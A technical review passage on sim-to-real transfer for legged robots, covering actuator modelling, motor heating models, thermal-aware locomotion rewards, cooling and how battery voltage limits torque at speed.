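The simulator drew a new k for each joint every 100 ms, from a range of 5 to 40, so a joint moving at 1 rad/s lost 5 to 40 N·m of torque. The researchers chose the range by comparing simulation with logs from the real robot. They also gave the policy a new input, the torque each motor had actually applied in the previous step. On the robot, they calculated this from the measured current, the torque constant and the gear ratio.

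Three policies were trained to separate the effect of simulating degraded motors from the effect of torque input. Policy A trained with perfect simulated motors and no torque input, and on the robot its feet collided when the swinging leg landed. Policy B trained with degraded motors, but its torque inputs always read zero. It looked robust in simulation, but on the robot its feet also collided and its leg swung considerably faster. Policy C trained with both degraded motors and torque input. It walked several metres, turned, and crossed obstacles up to 2 cm high without its feet colliding.

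Policy B is the most relevant to hardware state. Its training included weak motors, but it still failed on the robot, apparently because it had no input showing how weak the motors were at that moment. Adding that input fixed the problem. However, the evidence comes from one robot, and Singh and colleagues describe the differences from observation and torque logs instead of counting failures over many trials.

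Even with its new input, policy C could react to a torque error only after the error had occurred, and the knee tracked the requested torque about as poorly as under policy A. The input reflects torque only at the motor, so it misses friction in the gears, which Singh and colleagues randomized instead. It would also be wrong if the motor's torque constant changed, because the calculation assumes that constant is fixed.

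### Current practice

Recent work has moved towards fitting a few physical parameters automatically. Spot, a commercial quadruped from Boston Dynamics, is a favourable case for simulation because its drives measure and correct their output torque. In *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot*, Miller, Yu and colleagues (2025) still found that their first policies got less torque than expected on the robot, swung the legs back too slowly and overshot joint positions. They then fitted eight numbers: one friction value for the hips, one for the knees, and six that describe how the knee's maximum torque falls with speed.

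Miller and colleagues compared simulated and real runs by their distributions, or how often each joint angle, speed and action occurred over whole runs. Comparing the runs moment by moment would not work well, because small errors accumulate until the two drift apart, and the robot cannot measure everything needed to start the simulator in exactly the same state. One of their two measures, the Wasserstein distance, is the least movement that turns one distribution into the other. The second compares the averages of the two distributions after mapping both into a space with more dimensions.

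The real data came from four command sequences, such as running at 4 m/s, with five runs of each. An evolutionary search tried 10 sets of parameters in each of 100 rounds. It started from a maximum knee torque of 70 N·m in both directions and ended at about 97 N·m in one and 109 N·m in the other. With a policy trained in the old simulator, Spot's top speed was 3.8 m/s. After the researchers retrained the policy with the fitted values and made minor changes to the reward weights, Spot reached 5.2 m/s. The manufacturer's default controller reaches 1.6 m/s.

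The fit did not fully close the gap. In a run at speeds up to 4 m/s, the real knees still struggled to produce the negative torque that swings the leg through, and the swing took longer than in simulation. Miller and colleagues attribute this to power distribution limits that their model omits. They list the power supply's dependence on temperature and charge among the features one could fit, but did not fit it.

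Bjelonic and colleagues take the fit further in PACE, the method described earlier that uses recordings of legs swinging in the air. On ANYmal, they compared a policy trained with PACE against one trained with the manufacturer's current actuator network and one trained with no actuator model, using the same rewards for all three. With the policy trained without an actuator model, the robot could not walk forward, and a crane had to catch it. The other two policies averaged about 0.85 m/s when commanded to walk at 1 m/s.

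In the air, the fitted simulator followed the real joints more closely than the network, which showed a constant offset of about 5 degrees at one hip. PACE fits an angle offset for each joint, so it can compensate for such an error. The result suggests that equations failed in 2019 more because they were tuned by hand than because of a limitation of equations themselves. This evidence is not conclusive, because the ANYmal in the PACE tests weighs about 53 kg and the 2019 one weighed 32 kg.

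The fitted values can include errors from other parts of the model. For Tytan's hip, the search on the whole robot returned an inertia of 0.106 kg·m², of which the rotor and the drive's compensation software account for only about 0.025. Bjelonic and colleagues conclude that the design files underestimate the inertia of the leg, particularly the thigh, and that the search added the missing inertia to the joint. This does little harm for walking, since the simulated leg moves correctly, but it means a fitted value can change for reasons unrelated to the part it is named after.

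As on Spot, the simulator left out a limit on the electrical supply. One ANYmal policy ran at about 4 m/s in simulation but peaked near 3 m/s on hardware, where the battery reached its 32 A current limit. Neither method could have found this limit by modelling each joint separately, because all twelve motors draw on one battery. Hwangbo and colleagues had modelled each actuator separately and warned that this might not be valid for hydraulic joints that share an accumulator. Electric joints are coupled in much the same way when their shared battery reaches its limit.

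No single method has become standard. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* still uses an actuator network for the Unitree Go1, and reports significant difficulty transferring policies to the robot before adding the network. Chen and colleagues measured torque-speed curves for the Booster T1's actuators and used them to set fixed limits, such as 60 N·m and 12.57 rad/s at the knee. Those limits describe the motors at the supply voltage used for the measurements.

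### Fitting one robot or training for a range

Identification and randomization are often presented as rivals, and researchers disagree about how much randomization a policy needs. *Dynamics Randomization Revisited* (2020), a study of quadruped walking, found that randomizing the robot's dynamics often barely improved robustness. The stiffness of the joint controller and the choice of observations mattered more to whether a policy transferred. The paper recommends using simulation to find the few quantities the policy is most sensitive to, such as latency on the Minitaur or the actuators on ANYmal, and modelling or randomizing only those.

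The argument against wide randomization ranges is that they reduce performance, because one gait has to suit both weak and strong motors. An accurate simulator makes this compromise unnecessary. Bjelonic and colleagues report that ANYmal walked with straighter knees once they stopped randomizing its dynamics. Straighter legs need less torque to hold the body up.

It is harder to say how much wide randomization ranges reduce performance. Bjelonic and colleagues report that the energy ANYmal uses per metre, divided by its weight, fell by about 32%, from 1.86 to 1.27 (dimensionless). But the old figure comes from an ANYmal C on a 26 °C day and the new one from an ANYmal D at 10 °C. Some of the gain may therefore come from the newer hardware or the weather, rather than from the better simulator or dropping randomization.

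There is also evidence for randomization. On HRP-5P, policies trained without it swung their legs differently than in simulation and made the robot slightly unstable. Singh and colleagues got their best results by randomizing link masses within 5%, centres of mass within 5 cm, and joint friction within a narrow range. A network that saw only the current observation walked better on the robot than one that also saw the previous three. They think this is because the narrow ranges left little to infer from past observations. If that is right, memory should become more useful as the hardware varies more, and policies that estimate their own load rely on memory for this reason.

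*Walk These Ways* (2022) measured properties that do not change instead of randomizing them, because randomizing them makes a policy needlessly cautious. It measured a latency of about 20 ms and simulated it as a constant delay. It randomized body mass, motor strength and the calibration of the joint angles. Engineers applying this rule over a robot's whole life would measure gear ratios, link lengths and rotor inertia once, and treat motor strength, friction and sensor offsets as variables. Latency may not belong with the fixed properties, since it can vary from one moment to the next.

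Many published pipelines do not follow this division closely. Miller and colleagues randomized ground friction and body mass but kept joint friction and torque limits at their fitted values. Bjelonic and colleagues randomized the ground and the pushes but no joint properties. Chen and colleagues measured their motors but still varied joint stiffness and damping in training, which comes closer to preparing for hardware that changes.

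### What a fit holds fixed

A simulator fitted to recordings of a robot reflects the robot's temperature, battery charge and wear at the time, even though none of them is a parameter. The 20 seconds of data that PACE needs and the four minutes used to train ANYmal's original actuator network are both too short for these conditions to change much. The assumption that they stay fixed is hard to see in an actuator network, whose only inputs are position errors and speeds. If it was trained on recordings of cool motors, it will keep predicting a cool motor's torque after the motors heat up.

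PACE can also record a temporary state under the wrong name. Suppose the motors are weak during the recording and deliver only 90% of the requested torque. A leg swinging in the air then obeys, if one ignores its weight and the constant part of friction,

I a + d v = 0.9 τ

If a joint delivers only 90% of its commanded torque, dividing its equation of motion by 0.9 gives the equation of a joint with full torque and 11% more inertia and damping, so the two joints move identically. PACE takes the gains as known, so its search returns the joint with more inertia and damping. Bjelonic and colleagues acknowledge that the fitted inertia and damping scale with any error in the motor constant.

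On the ground, the fitted simulator no longer matches the robot. The knee from the earlier example needs 10 N·m and has a gain of 40 N·m per radian. In the simulator it rests 0.25 radians from its target. On the robot, with its weak motor, it rests 0.28 radians away, about 1.6 degrees lower than in the simulator. A policy trained in that simulator therefore learns too small a margin. The error is modest in this example, but it would grow with the load and with the loss of torque.

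Hwangbo and colleagues provide the main evidence that hardware changes need not make learned controllers fail. They ran their policies on ANYmal for more than three months without modification, while the robot was also used heavily with other controllers. In that time the robot's configuration changed by about 2 kg and one drive received a spring three times as stiff, but all the policies kept working. This may be partly because they had trained with noisy speed readings and with link masses varied by 15%, so a 2 kg change on a 32 kg robot was well within range. ANYmal's drives also measure and correct joint torque, which could compensate for much of the motors' ageing. The claim covers wear and changed parts, but not motors near their temperature limit or a nearly empty battery.

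Engineers can repeat the fit when the hardware changes. Bjelonic and colleagues say that one set of fitted values can serve several ANYmals, though wear and different firmware may leave small errors. As a simpler alternative to refitting, they propose for future work that the robot adjust a single scale factor on inertia and damping while it operates, to follow wear and temperature. Neither refitting nor rescaling helps with a state that the simulator does not represent at all.

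In *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion*, Ségas, Opra and colleagues (2026) used the PACE method to fit a simulator to the Unitree Go2, then trained a walking policy in it with payloads of up to 5 kg. With 5 kg on its back in a 22 °C room, the real robot walked at 1 m/s for 19 minutes, then shut down because a motor was too hot. The payload was inside the training range, and the fitted dynamics were good enough for more than a kilometre of walking. But a training episode lasts a few seconds and a motor takes tens of minutes to heat up, so training gave the policy no incentive to keep the motors cool.

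## Motor heating

The Go2 that shut down after 19 minutes did so because one motor had produced heat faster than the leg could shed it. None of its parts had broken, and judging by its power draw, it had used only about a fifth of its battery charge. Any policy that keeps loading one joint can overheat a motor in the same way.

### How one motor heats up

A motor produces torque by passing current through copper windings, and the current heats the copper. The heat per second is I²R, where I is the current and R the electrical resistance of the windings. Torque is proportional to current, so heat grows with the square of torque. For the hip and thigh joints of the Go2, Ségas and colleagues measured

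P = 0.494 τ²

where P is the heat in watts and τ the joint torque in N·m, with the windings at 25 °C. A steady 5 N·m produces about 12 W, and doubling it to 10 N·m quadruples the heat to 49 W. The calf motors drive their joints through an extra gear ratio of about 1.92, so 10 N·m at the calf joint costs only 13 W.

Because heat rises with the square of torque, bursts heat a motor more than their average torque suggests. An ankle that delivers 40 N·m for a fifth of each second and nothing in between averages 8 N·m, but it produces five times as much heat as a steady 8 N·m. Data sheets can mislead because, according to *Human-Level Actuation for Humanoids* (2025), peak-torque ratings often describe bursts of less than half a second, whereas climbing stairs or lifting repeatedly takes minutes of sustained torque.

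The simplest model of the motor's temperature, which Qian, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot*, take as their starting point, treats the motor as a single lump of material:

C dT/dt = P − (T − T_a) / R_th

Here T is the motor's temperature and T_a that of the surrounding air. C is the heat capacity, the energy needed to warm the motor by one degree, which is 421 joules on the Go2. R_th is the thermal resistance, the number of degrees by which the motor must exceed the air to lose one watt. If the heat stays constant and the motor starts at air temperature, the solution is

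T(t) = T_a + P R_th (1 − e^(−t / (R_th C)))

At a constant heating power P, the motor ends up P R_th hotter than the air, and it covers about 63% of that rise in one time constant, R_th C. Ségas and colleagues report that an extra 10 W eventually makes a Go2 motor roughly 20 °C hotter. Their figures correspond to a thermal resistance of about 2 °C per watt and a time constant of about 14 minutes. In practice, time constants run to tens of minutes because the rest of the robot warms up too. For the humanoid arm in *RAIPAL* (2026), researchers found R_th and C for each joint by driving it with a constant current in a 20 °C room and recording the temperature.

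### How neighbouring motors heat each other

The motors of a robot leg sit close together, and on the Go2 the calf motor is mounted beside the thigh motor. A model of the whole robot therefore needs one equation per motor, with terms for the heat that flows between them:

C dT_i/dt = P_i − g_i (T_i − T_a) − Σ_j g_ij (T_i − T_j)

The conductance g_i is the rate at which motor i loses heat to the air per degree of temperature difference, and g_ij is the corresponding rate for heat passed to neighbour j. For the Unitree A1, an older quadruped, Qian and colleagues use a network of 14 nodes: the twelve motors, the onboard computer and the surrounding air. Ségas and colleagues use 13 nodes for the Go2: the twelve motors and the trunk.

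In the fitted model, a front calf motor at 1 m/s loses about 0.27 W to the air for each degree it is hotter than the air, and 0.335 W to the thigh motor for each degree it is hotter than that motor. Solving the equations for the two motors together, with the hip and trunk held at fixed temperatures, shows that an extra 10 W in the calf motor makes it about 22 °C hotter and the thigh motor about 11 °C hotter, though the thigh does no extra work. If the calf motor could lose heat only to the air, it would become 37 °C hotter. Because the two motors heat each other, a gait that relieves the calf by loading the thigh gains less than a calculation from torques alone would predict.

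Cooling also varies from joint to joint. The Go2's hip motors sit deep in the trunk and lose less than half as much heat to still air as the thigh and calf motors. The rear legs walk in the wake of the front ones and get about 69% of the extra cooling that comes from moving. In *Long-Distance Real-World Navigation of the Legged-Wheeled Robot Go2-W* (Matsuzawa, Irie and colleagues, 2026), the rear-left hip motor of the wheeled version heated faster than the other motors in both runs over an outdoor course.

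Besides the heat from torque, each Go2 actuator produces 1.9 W of heat whenever the robot is switched on, plus friction heat that grows with joint speed. The trunk produces another 21 W, and its heat capacity is 43 times that of a motor, so it keeps warming for most of an hour.

Temperature recordings alone cannot determine all these numbers, because doubling every heat source, conductance and capacity would leave the temperature curves unchanged. Ségas and colleagues set the scale by measuring the power drawn from the battery. When they fitted the same model to temperatures only, it estimated the robot's idle power at 18 W, compared with the 44 W they had measured. The properly scaled model predicted all twelve motor temperatures with a mean error below 1 °C over 21 runs not used for fitting, which included a second Go2 and several controllers. All 21 runs took place indoors, so the model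 was not tested in wind or direct sun.

### What heat does to the joint

Heat raises the resistance of a motor's windings, weakens its magnets and eventually triggers its thermal protection. Each of these effects affects the policy differently.

The resistance of copper rises by 0.393% per degree, so a motor that has warmed by 60 °C has about 24% more resistance and produces 24% more heat for the same current. The extra heat warms the motor further. In the simple model above, a motor that produces 20 W when cool settles about 47 °C above the air, compared with 40 °C if its resistance stayed constant. If it produces around 127 W when cool, which corresponds to 16 N·m at a thigh joint, the model has no steady temperature.

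When a motor's resistance rises, a drive that regulates current raises its voltage to compensate, so torque stays the same as long as the battery can supply that voltage. The higher resistance still shortens the time to shutdown, but the policy's observations don't change. In a motor like the Minitaur's, the drive sets a voltage and lets the current follow, so higher resistance reduces torque. With 24% more resistance, the motor draws about 19% less current when stalled.

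Heat weakens a motor's magnets, which reduces the torque of a current-controlled joint. The neodymium magnets common in robot joints typically lose about 0.1% of their strength per °C of warming, or 6% over 60 °C, and the torque per ampere falls with it. The drive still computes the current from the torque constant of a cool motor, so the joint produces less torque than the controller commanded.

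In *Autonomous Track Racing with a Commercially Available Humanoid*, Inami, Sato and colleagues (2026) prepared a running policy for a much larger loss by letting each joint's torque constant fall in simulation by an average of 28% when fully heated. They assumed this figure rather than measuring it, and it looks high for magnets that are merely warm. With a 28% loss, the knee from the earlier example would have to request 13.9 N·m instead of 10 and would sink by almost 6 degrees. Its current would rise by 39% and the heat it produces would nearly double, so a weakened motor also warms faster.

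In *Test-Time Adaptation of Manipulation Policies Under Actuator Degradation* (2026), Sagar and Senanayake tested whether heat makes a learned policy fail before any protection cuts in. They trained a policy in simulation to lift an object and ran it on the SO-101, a low-cost robot arm. With all joints below 45 °C, the policy succeeded in all 20 trials. After they worked the arm under load until the shoulder was above 50 °C, the policy succeeded in 15 of 20, and with a hot shoulder and wrist, in 14 of 20. If heat made no difference, a gap as large as that between 20 and 14 successes would appear by chance about one time in fifty.

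This comes close to the sorting test proposed earlier, since the policy and task stayed the same while the hardware state changed, but working the arm under load may have changed more than its temperature. The researchers then added a small network that reads each joint's temperature, current and voltage and adjusts the policy's commands, leaving them unchanged when all readings are normal. With this adapter, the arm succeeded in 17 of 20 trials in each of the two hot conditions. That was two more successes than without it in one condition and three more in the other, too few to establish that the adapter helped. The adapter's training also relied on assumed curves for how capacity falls with temperature.

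Thermal protection is abrupt. Ségas and colleagues observed the Go2 shutting down when any motor reached about 86 °C. The manufacturer does not publish a threshold for the Go2-W, but Matsuzawa and colleagues found that the robot stops at about 85 °C. Inami and colleagues found that the firmware's protection activated at 130 °C on the Unitree G1, a small humanoid.

The G1 figure is for the power transistors in the motor driver, so it is not comparable with the others. These transistors are small and heat quickly. During a 100 m race they went from 52 °C to 120 °C in 22 seconds, whereas the Go2's reported motor temperatures take minutes to change by that much. A single temperature limit per robot is therefore a simplification, because the transistors may reach their limit in a sprint and the windings may reach theirs in a long walk.

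### Overheating in humanoids, arms and hands

Before Inami and colleagues took any countermeasures, the G1's protection shut off its motors after about 50 m of running and the robot fell. In *FALCON* (2025), a study of humanoids that walk while handling heavy objects, the robot struggled to carry more than 2 kg per arm because its wrist motors overheated. In a simulator that limited torque but did not model heat, the same policy carried over 3 kg per arm. Pulling a cart was less of a problem because it needs only short bursts of high torque.

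Small servo motors have the same problem when they hold still against a load. In *The Open Ant* (2026), researchers stalled the joints of two versions of a walking research robot by placing a heavy weight on each, and kept commanding a downward torque. The lighter version reached its 72 °C limit and shut down after about 30 minutes. The other, with stronger motors and an 80 °C limit, kept working for the full hour. A stalled joint is an unfavourable case because it uses current and produces heat without moving, and the robot gets no airflow.

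Some robots do not run hot. The hand in *Ruka-v2* (2026) ran continuously for five hours without a shutdown, and its motors peaked at about 31 °C in the fingers and 46 °C in the wrist. The RAIPAL arm moved two 5 kg discs, one in each hand, for 25 minutes along a path that included the worst pose for each joint.

Learned controllers do not necessarily heat a robot more than conventional ones. Matsuzawa and colleagues compared two controllers on the Go2-W at 1 m/s, aligning the recordings so that both began at the same temperature. With the manufacturer's controller, the temperature reached 84 °C after 34 minutes and the robot stopped. With a policy they had trained for flat ground, it levelled off near 60 °C. How much a learned controller heats the robot depends on whether its training, deliberately or not, favoured low torque in the joint that heats most.

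### Why training hardly notices temperature

A policy could in principle learn to avoid overheating from a simulator that models heat, but a training episode is too short for the motor's temperature to change much. An extra 10 W in a Go2 motor adds 200 J over a 20-second episode, which warms the motor by about half a degree, given its heat capacity of 421 J/°C. If sustained, the same 10 W raises the motor's final temperature by about 20 °C. Within one episode, a gait that would eventually shut the robot down therefore looks almost identical to one that would not.

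Discounting makes the problem worse. Inami and colleagues train at 50 steps per second with the common discount factor of 0.99 per step. A reward two seconds ahead then counts for 37% of its value, and one 20 seconds ahead for about 0.004%. A fall caused by a shutdown 19 minutes later counts for effectively nothing.

Longer episodes would not help much, because the discount would still remove distant consequences, and simulating 20 minutes of walking per episode would slow training enormously. The obvious substitute is to penalise squared torque, which responds immediately to the policy's actions. Inami and colleagues used such a penalty on the G1's hip, its hottest joint. But a penalty summed over all joints rewards saving 10 W in a cool motor as much as saving 10 W in the motor about to shut down. It also ignores friction heat and the heat that neighbouring motors exchange.

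Inami and colleagues sped up motor heating in simulation, using a time constant of 5 seconds so that torque drops within a single 40-second episode. The policy gets no temperature reading and has to keep working as its joints weaken. This trains robustness to heat, but they don't claim that it reduces heating. They ran no comparison without the simulated heating, so its contribution is unknown.

### Policies that read motor temperatures

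One way round the timing problem is to reward how fast a motor warms instead of how hot it is. The rate changes as soon as the torque does. Müller, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *Olaf*, introduced such a reward for a walking robot in the shape of the Disney character. Its heavy head rests on small motors inside a slim neck, under a costume. They required each neck motor to satisfy

dT/dt ≤ γ (T_max − T)

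This is a control barrier function, a rule that keeps a system inside a safe region by restricting how fast it may approach the edge. A motor well below the limit may warm quickly, a motor at the limit may not warm at all, and a motor above it must cool. The constant γ sets how early the restriction takes effect. The training reward falls by the amount each motor violates the rule, and the policy receives the motor temperatures as inputs.

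While the robot looked upward and turned its head, a policy trained without this reward heated one neck motor to 100 °C within 40 seconds, and the researchers stopped the test. With the reward, the robot repeated the motion for an hour and the motor settled at about 77 °C, below its 80 °C limit, because the policy let the head sink towards a more level position as the motor warmed. The neck is an easier case than a leg. If the fitted constants are per second, as the test seems to confirm, the motor's time constant is about 26 seconds, so its temperature changes considerably within an episode.

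Qian and colleagues applied the same rule to all twelve motors of the A1, with a limit of 60 °C. Motor temperatures barely change within a 20-second episode, so the team started each simulated robot with motors at random temperatures, up to 10 °C above the limit, to make the policy train on hot motors often. They also added payloads of up to 4 kg and persistent external forces, because the motors rarely got hot enough without them.

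A policy trained without the temperature reward walked the real A1 over flat ground at 1 m/s with a 3 kg load, but stopped after about 7 minutes when the front-left knee motor overheated. The temperature-aware policy walked for about 27 minutes, until the battery was empty, and no motor reached 60 °C. Qian and colleagues compared the two policies in simulation, with a 4 kg load to one side, to find out how the new gait kept the motors cooler. It carried the body higher and pitched it more, so the legs produced more vertical force from the same torque. The torque at a knee is roughly the vertical force on the foot times the horizontal distance from knee to foot, so halving that distance halves the torque and cuts the heat to a quarter.

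The drawback was a cautious gait even when the motors were cool, which Qian and colleagues say limits the robot on stairs and steep slopes. The policy received the temperatures as inputs but evidently did not use them to switch between a bold gait and a careful one. The reward may be part of the reason. It clips each temperature to between 55 and 65 °C before applying the rule, so a motor at 25 °C gets no more room to warm than one at 55 °C. The reward can then penalise fast warming in a motor that is far below its limit.

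Wan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Balance Motor Thermal Safety and Quadrupedal Locomotion Performance*, think a single network cannot represent both styles of walking. They trained an ordinary policy for rough terrain, froze it, and then trained a second, residual policy that reads the motor temperatures and adds a correction to the first policy's target angles. A penalty on the size of the correction keeps it small unless the motors are hot enough to need a larger one.

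Their temperature reward multiplies each motor's warming rate by a weight that depends on how hot the motor is, so the policy is rewarded for cooling a hot motor as well as for not heating it. They describe the weight as almost zero for cool motors and rising exponentially from about 50 °C. The expression e^(0.35 (T − 60)) behaves this way, giving 0.00003 at 30 °C, 0.03 at 50 °C and 1 at 60 °C. The printed formula also contains a minimum that would hold the weight at 1 for every motor below 60 °C, which contradicts their description.

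For comparison, they also fine-tuned a single network with the same temperature reward. It learned to stand still on rough terrain, so they had to fine-tune it on nearly flat ground instead. It walked stiffly there and mostly failed on stairs.

In simulation, the residual policy reduced overheating when the motors started hot, but it often drifted off its path. Robots carrying 3 kg climbed stairs and slopes from three starting temperatures, with 300 trials for each case. With motors starting at 30 °C, the residual policy did about as well as the frozen one. At 58 °C, the frozen policy overheated a motor in about 70% of trials and the residual policy in fewer than 10%. But the residual policy drifted off its path in about 70% of the trials on stairs and 45% on slopes, apparently because turning away from the climb eased the strain on the motors. On a real staircase with an open side, this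 drift would also be dangerous, and hot motors would still trigger it.

Outdoors, the real A1 carried 3 kg along a 650 m route with slopes, grass, cobblestones and stairs. Under the frozen policy alone, a knee motor passed the limit after about 5 minutes and the robot failed before halfway. The single-network policy fell on the way down some stairs. The residual policy finished in about 13 minutes with every motor below 50 °C. The corrections therefore slowed heating, but the robot never got hot enough to show whether it would drift in reality.

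### Predicting the final temperature instead

Ségas and colleagues object to basing the reward on the warming rate. The same gait warms a cold motor quickly and a motor near its final temperature hardly at all, so the reward depends on the motor's starting temperature as well as the gait. They base the reward on the final temperature instead, which depends only on the gait and the surroundings.

For a single motor, setting dT/dt to zero gives T_final = T_a + P R_th, where P can be calculated directly from the torque. For the whole robot, it gives 13 linear equations in 13 unknown temperatures. The simulator averages squared torque and joint speed over about one second, then solves the equations to get the temperatures the motors would reach if the robot kept walking the same way indefinitely. The calculation takes microseconds, so it can run at every training step, and the policy receives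 a penalty for a bad gait within about a second.

The calculation uses the commanded walking speed rather than the measured one. Otherwise the policy could lower its predicted temperatures by walking faster than commanded, because the model assumes more airflow at higher speeds.

The reward combines the twelve predicted motor temperatures into one penalty. It rescales each temperature so that 40 °C becomes 0 and 80 °C becomes 1, then takes a power mean, which is the average of the 20th powers raised to the power 1/20. The result stays close to the value for the hottest motor. If one motor is heading for 80 °C and the rest for 40 °C, the penalty is 0.88, whereas twelve motors heading for 60 °C give 0.5. A plain average would give 0.08 and 0.5, and so would favor the gait that overheats one motor. The policy does not receive any temperatures.

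With 5 kg on its back in a 26 °C room, the Go2 walked at 1 m/s for 174 minutes and 10 km until the battery was empty, with its hottest motor 14 °C below the shutdown threshold. It walked upright and drew 142 W, whereas the earlier policy crouched and drew 244 W. At 244 W the same charge would have lasted about 100 minutes, so heat shortened the earlier policy's walk by about 80 minutes, and its higher power draw accounts for the rest of the difference in walking time.

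Both policies also ran without a payload on a 239 m factory circuit with a steep staircase, a ramp and sharp turns. With the baseline, the robot overheated after 25 laps. With the new policy, it completed 47 laps before the battery ran out, and its hottest motor peaked at 64 °C.

In simulation, the reward increased speed errors on stairs by 18 to 19%, or 0.02 to 0.03 m/s at a commanded 0.8 m/s, while position errors after climbing slopes fell by about 20%. At least 99.7% of simulated robots got through the hardest terrain without falling.

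### How strong the comparisons are

| Design | Robot and task | Without it | With it | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier reward, temperatures as input | A1, 3 kg, flat ground | stopped at 7 min | about 27 min, battery empty | motor temperature at the start |
| Residual policy, temperatures as input | A1, 3 kg, mixed outdoor route | overheated at about 5 min | about 13 min, route finished | outdoor conditions not controlled |
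| Predicted final temperature, no temperature input | Go2, 5 kg, flat ground | stopped at 19 min | 174 min, battery empty | room at 22 °C without, 26 °C with |
| Same | Go2, no load, factory circuit | stopped at 111 min | 193 min, battery empty | room at 23 °C without, 25 °C with |

Each line appears to rest on one run per policy. The gaps are large enough that chance is unlikely to explain them, and in the Go2 tests the baseline had the advantage of a cooler room, so the true gap is probably a little larger. The A1 tests are harder to interpret because Qian and colleagues could not give both policies the same starting temperature outdoors, and a motor that starts 15 °C warmer has already used a good part of its temperature margin. The times can't be used to rank the designs, because the robots, loads, routes and temperature limits all differ.

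A more serious doubt is that the baselines had little reason to save torque. Ségas and colleagues trained a stronger baseline by adding the largest squared-torque penalty with which a policy still learned to walk on every terrain. In simulation with a 5 kg load and 30 °C air, its hottest motor was heading for 80 °C, compared with 72 °C for the thermal reward and 131 °C for the ordinary baseline. They did not run the stronger baseline on the robot. The real Go2 ran about 5 °C hotter than simulated with this load, so in the 26 °C room the stronger baseline would probably have settled near 81 °C and might also have emptied the battery. These results suggest that a plain torque penalty provides most of the temperature reduction, and that the thermal reward lowers the temperature by perhaps another 8 °C.

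A motor's final temperature rises about one degree for each degree the air is warmer, so the walk that ended 14 °C below the threshold in a 26 °C room would reach it in a 40 °C room.

In that situation, the missing temperature input becomes a weakness, because the policy walks the same way whether its motors start at 25 °C or 80 °C. This does little harm if the gait's final temperature is below the threshold, since a hot motor generally cools towards the final temperature as the robot walks. But if heat and load push the final temperature to 95 °C, then in the simple one-motor model a motor starting at 25 °C takes about 29 minutes to reach 86 °C, and one starting at 80 °C takes about 7 minutes. A policy that reads temperatures could at least change its gait in those 7 minutes, while one that doesn't will keep walking the same way until the shutdown.

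A controller could combine the two approaches by using a low-heat gait by default and adding a correction for hot motors. None of the three groups has tested this combination on hardware.

### Slowing down and cooling the motors

Software outside the policy can also respond to heat. On the G1, Inami and colleagues monitored the hottest motor driver and lowered the speed limit towards 2 m/s once its temperature passed 120 °C. At 127 °C the software commanded a stop, 3 °C below the temperature at which the firmware would have cut the power. The policy had already trained on slower speeds, so it needed no retraining. In the 100 m race at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, the limiter activated after 22 seconds and the temperature peaked at 123 °C. In the 1500 m, a constant limit of 4 m/s kept the drivers at 119 °C, just below the threshold. The robot finished both races. This kind of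 limiter suits running, where going slower takes less torque, but it does little for a robot that overheats while standing under a load.

Better cooling lowers a motor's thermal resistance, R_th. The torque the motor can hold indefinitely is proportional to 1/√R_th, so halving R_th raises that torque by about 41%. Heat sinks kept the Open Ant's stalled motors below their 80 °C limit, and the G1 had metal plates that conducted heat from its leg motors to the housing.

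A liquid-cooled humanoid called Lightning, built by the phone maker Honor, won the Beijing half-marathon in April 2026 in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, according to the Associated Press' *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record* (2026). Scientific American (2026) reported that a liquid circuit adapted from Honor's smartphones cooled Lightning's motors. AMDT Lab's *Development of Integrated Liquid Cooling Joint Actuators for Humaniod Robot Applications* lists Tiangong, from the Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center, among the other entrants that used related technology.

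Robots used liquid cooling before the race. IEEE Spectrum's *This Robot Can Do More Pushups Because It Sweats* credits liquid-cooled motors with much of the Japanese team SCHAFT's success at the trials of the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a US government competition. It also describes a University of Tokyo humanoid that cools itself by letting water seep out through its frame.

It is hard to tell how much cooling contributed to Lightning's time, because the robot also had long legs modelled on those of elite runners. Pumps and radiators add weight that the motors have to carry. Cooling helps least in short efforts, because in the first seconds almost all the heat stays in the part that produces it. The G1's drivers reached the speed limiter's threshold within 22 seconds, even though its leg motors had cooling plates.

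## Battery voltage and the torque left at speed

A drive that regulates current can compensate for a hot motor's extra resistance only while the battery has voltage to spare. A spinning motor's back-EMF opposes the battery voltage, leaving less to drive current through the windings. A robot may therefore have enough torque while standing but too little while swinging a leg quickly. When the battery weakens, the torque available at high speed falls by a much larger percentage than the voltage does.

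### Why torque runs out at speed

At a steady speed, the supply has to cover both the voltage across the windings and the back-EMF:

V = I R + Kt v

V is the supply voltage, I the current, R the winding resistance, Kt the torque constant and v the motor's speed. Torque is Kt I, so the largest torque the supply can produce at that speed is

τ_max = Kt (V − Kt v) / R

At standstill this gives the stall torque, τ_s = Kt V / R. The torque falls linearly as speed rises and reaches zero at the no-load speed, v₀ = V / Kt, where the back-EMF equals the supply voltage. The region under the line is the motor's torque-speed envelope.

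Stall torque and no-load speed are both proportional to voltage. If the voltage drops to a fraction r of its nominal value, and τ_s and v₀ keep their nominal values, the limit becomes

τ_max = τ_s (r − v / v₀)

At full voltage, a motor running at 70% of its no-load speed can produce 30% of its stall torque. If the voltage drops by 15%, the motor can produce only 15% of its full-voltage stall torque at that speed, half as much as before. The same drop reduces a stationary motor's torque by 15% and leaves a motor running at 85% of its full-voltage no-load speed with none.

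Real envelopes are also flat at low speed, because engineers cap the torque to protect the windings. In that range, a moderate drop in voltage doesn't reduce the available torque. The knee limits that Miller and colleagues fitted to Spot have this shape. In one direction, the knee can give 97 N·m up to about 9.5 rad/s, and the limit then falls to zero at 25 rad/s. If the sloping part comes entirely from the supply voltage, a 15% drop moves the corner from 9.5 to 5.7 rad/s. The torque available at 17.5 rad/s then falls from 47 to 24 N·m, but the torque at 5 rad/s is unchanged. The robot that climbs stairs on a nearly empty battery is therefore most at risk when it has to move its knees fast, for instance to recover from a stumble.

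Shin, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Actuator-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for High-Speed Quadrupedal Locomotion*, tested what happens when training ignores the sloping edge. They trained two running policies for Hound, a 45 kg quadruped, and clipped the simulated torque to the envelope for only one of them. Both reached 6.5 m/s in simulation. On a treadmill, the policy trained with the envelope matched that speed, while the other reached 4.5 m/s and fell at 5 m/s. The two behaved similarly up to about 3.5 m/s, because slower running does not reach that edge.

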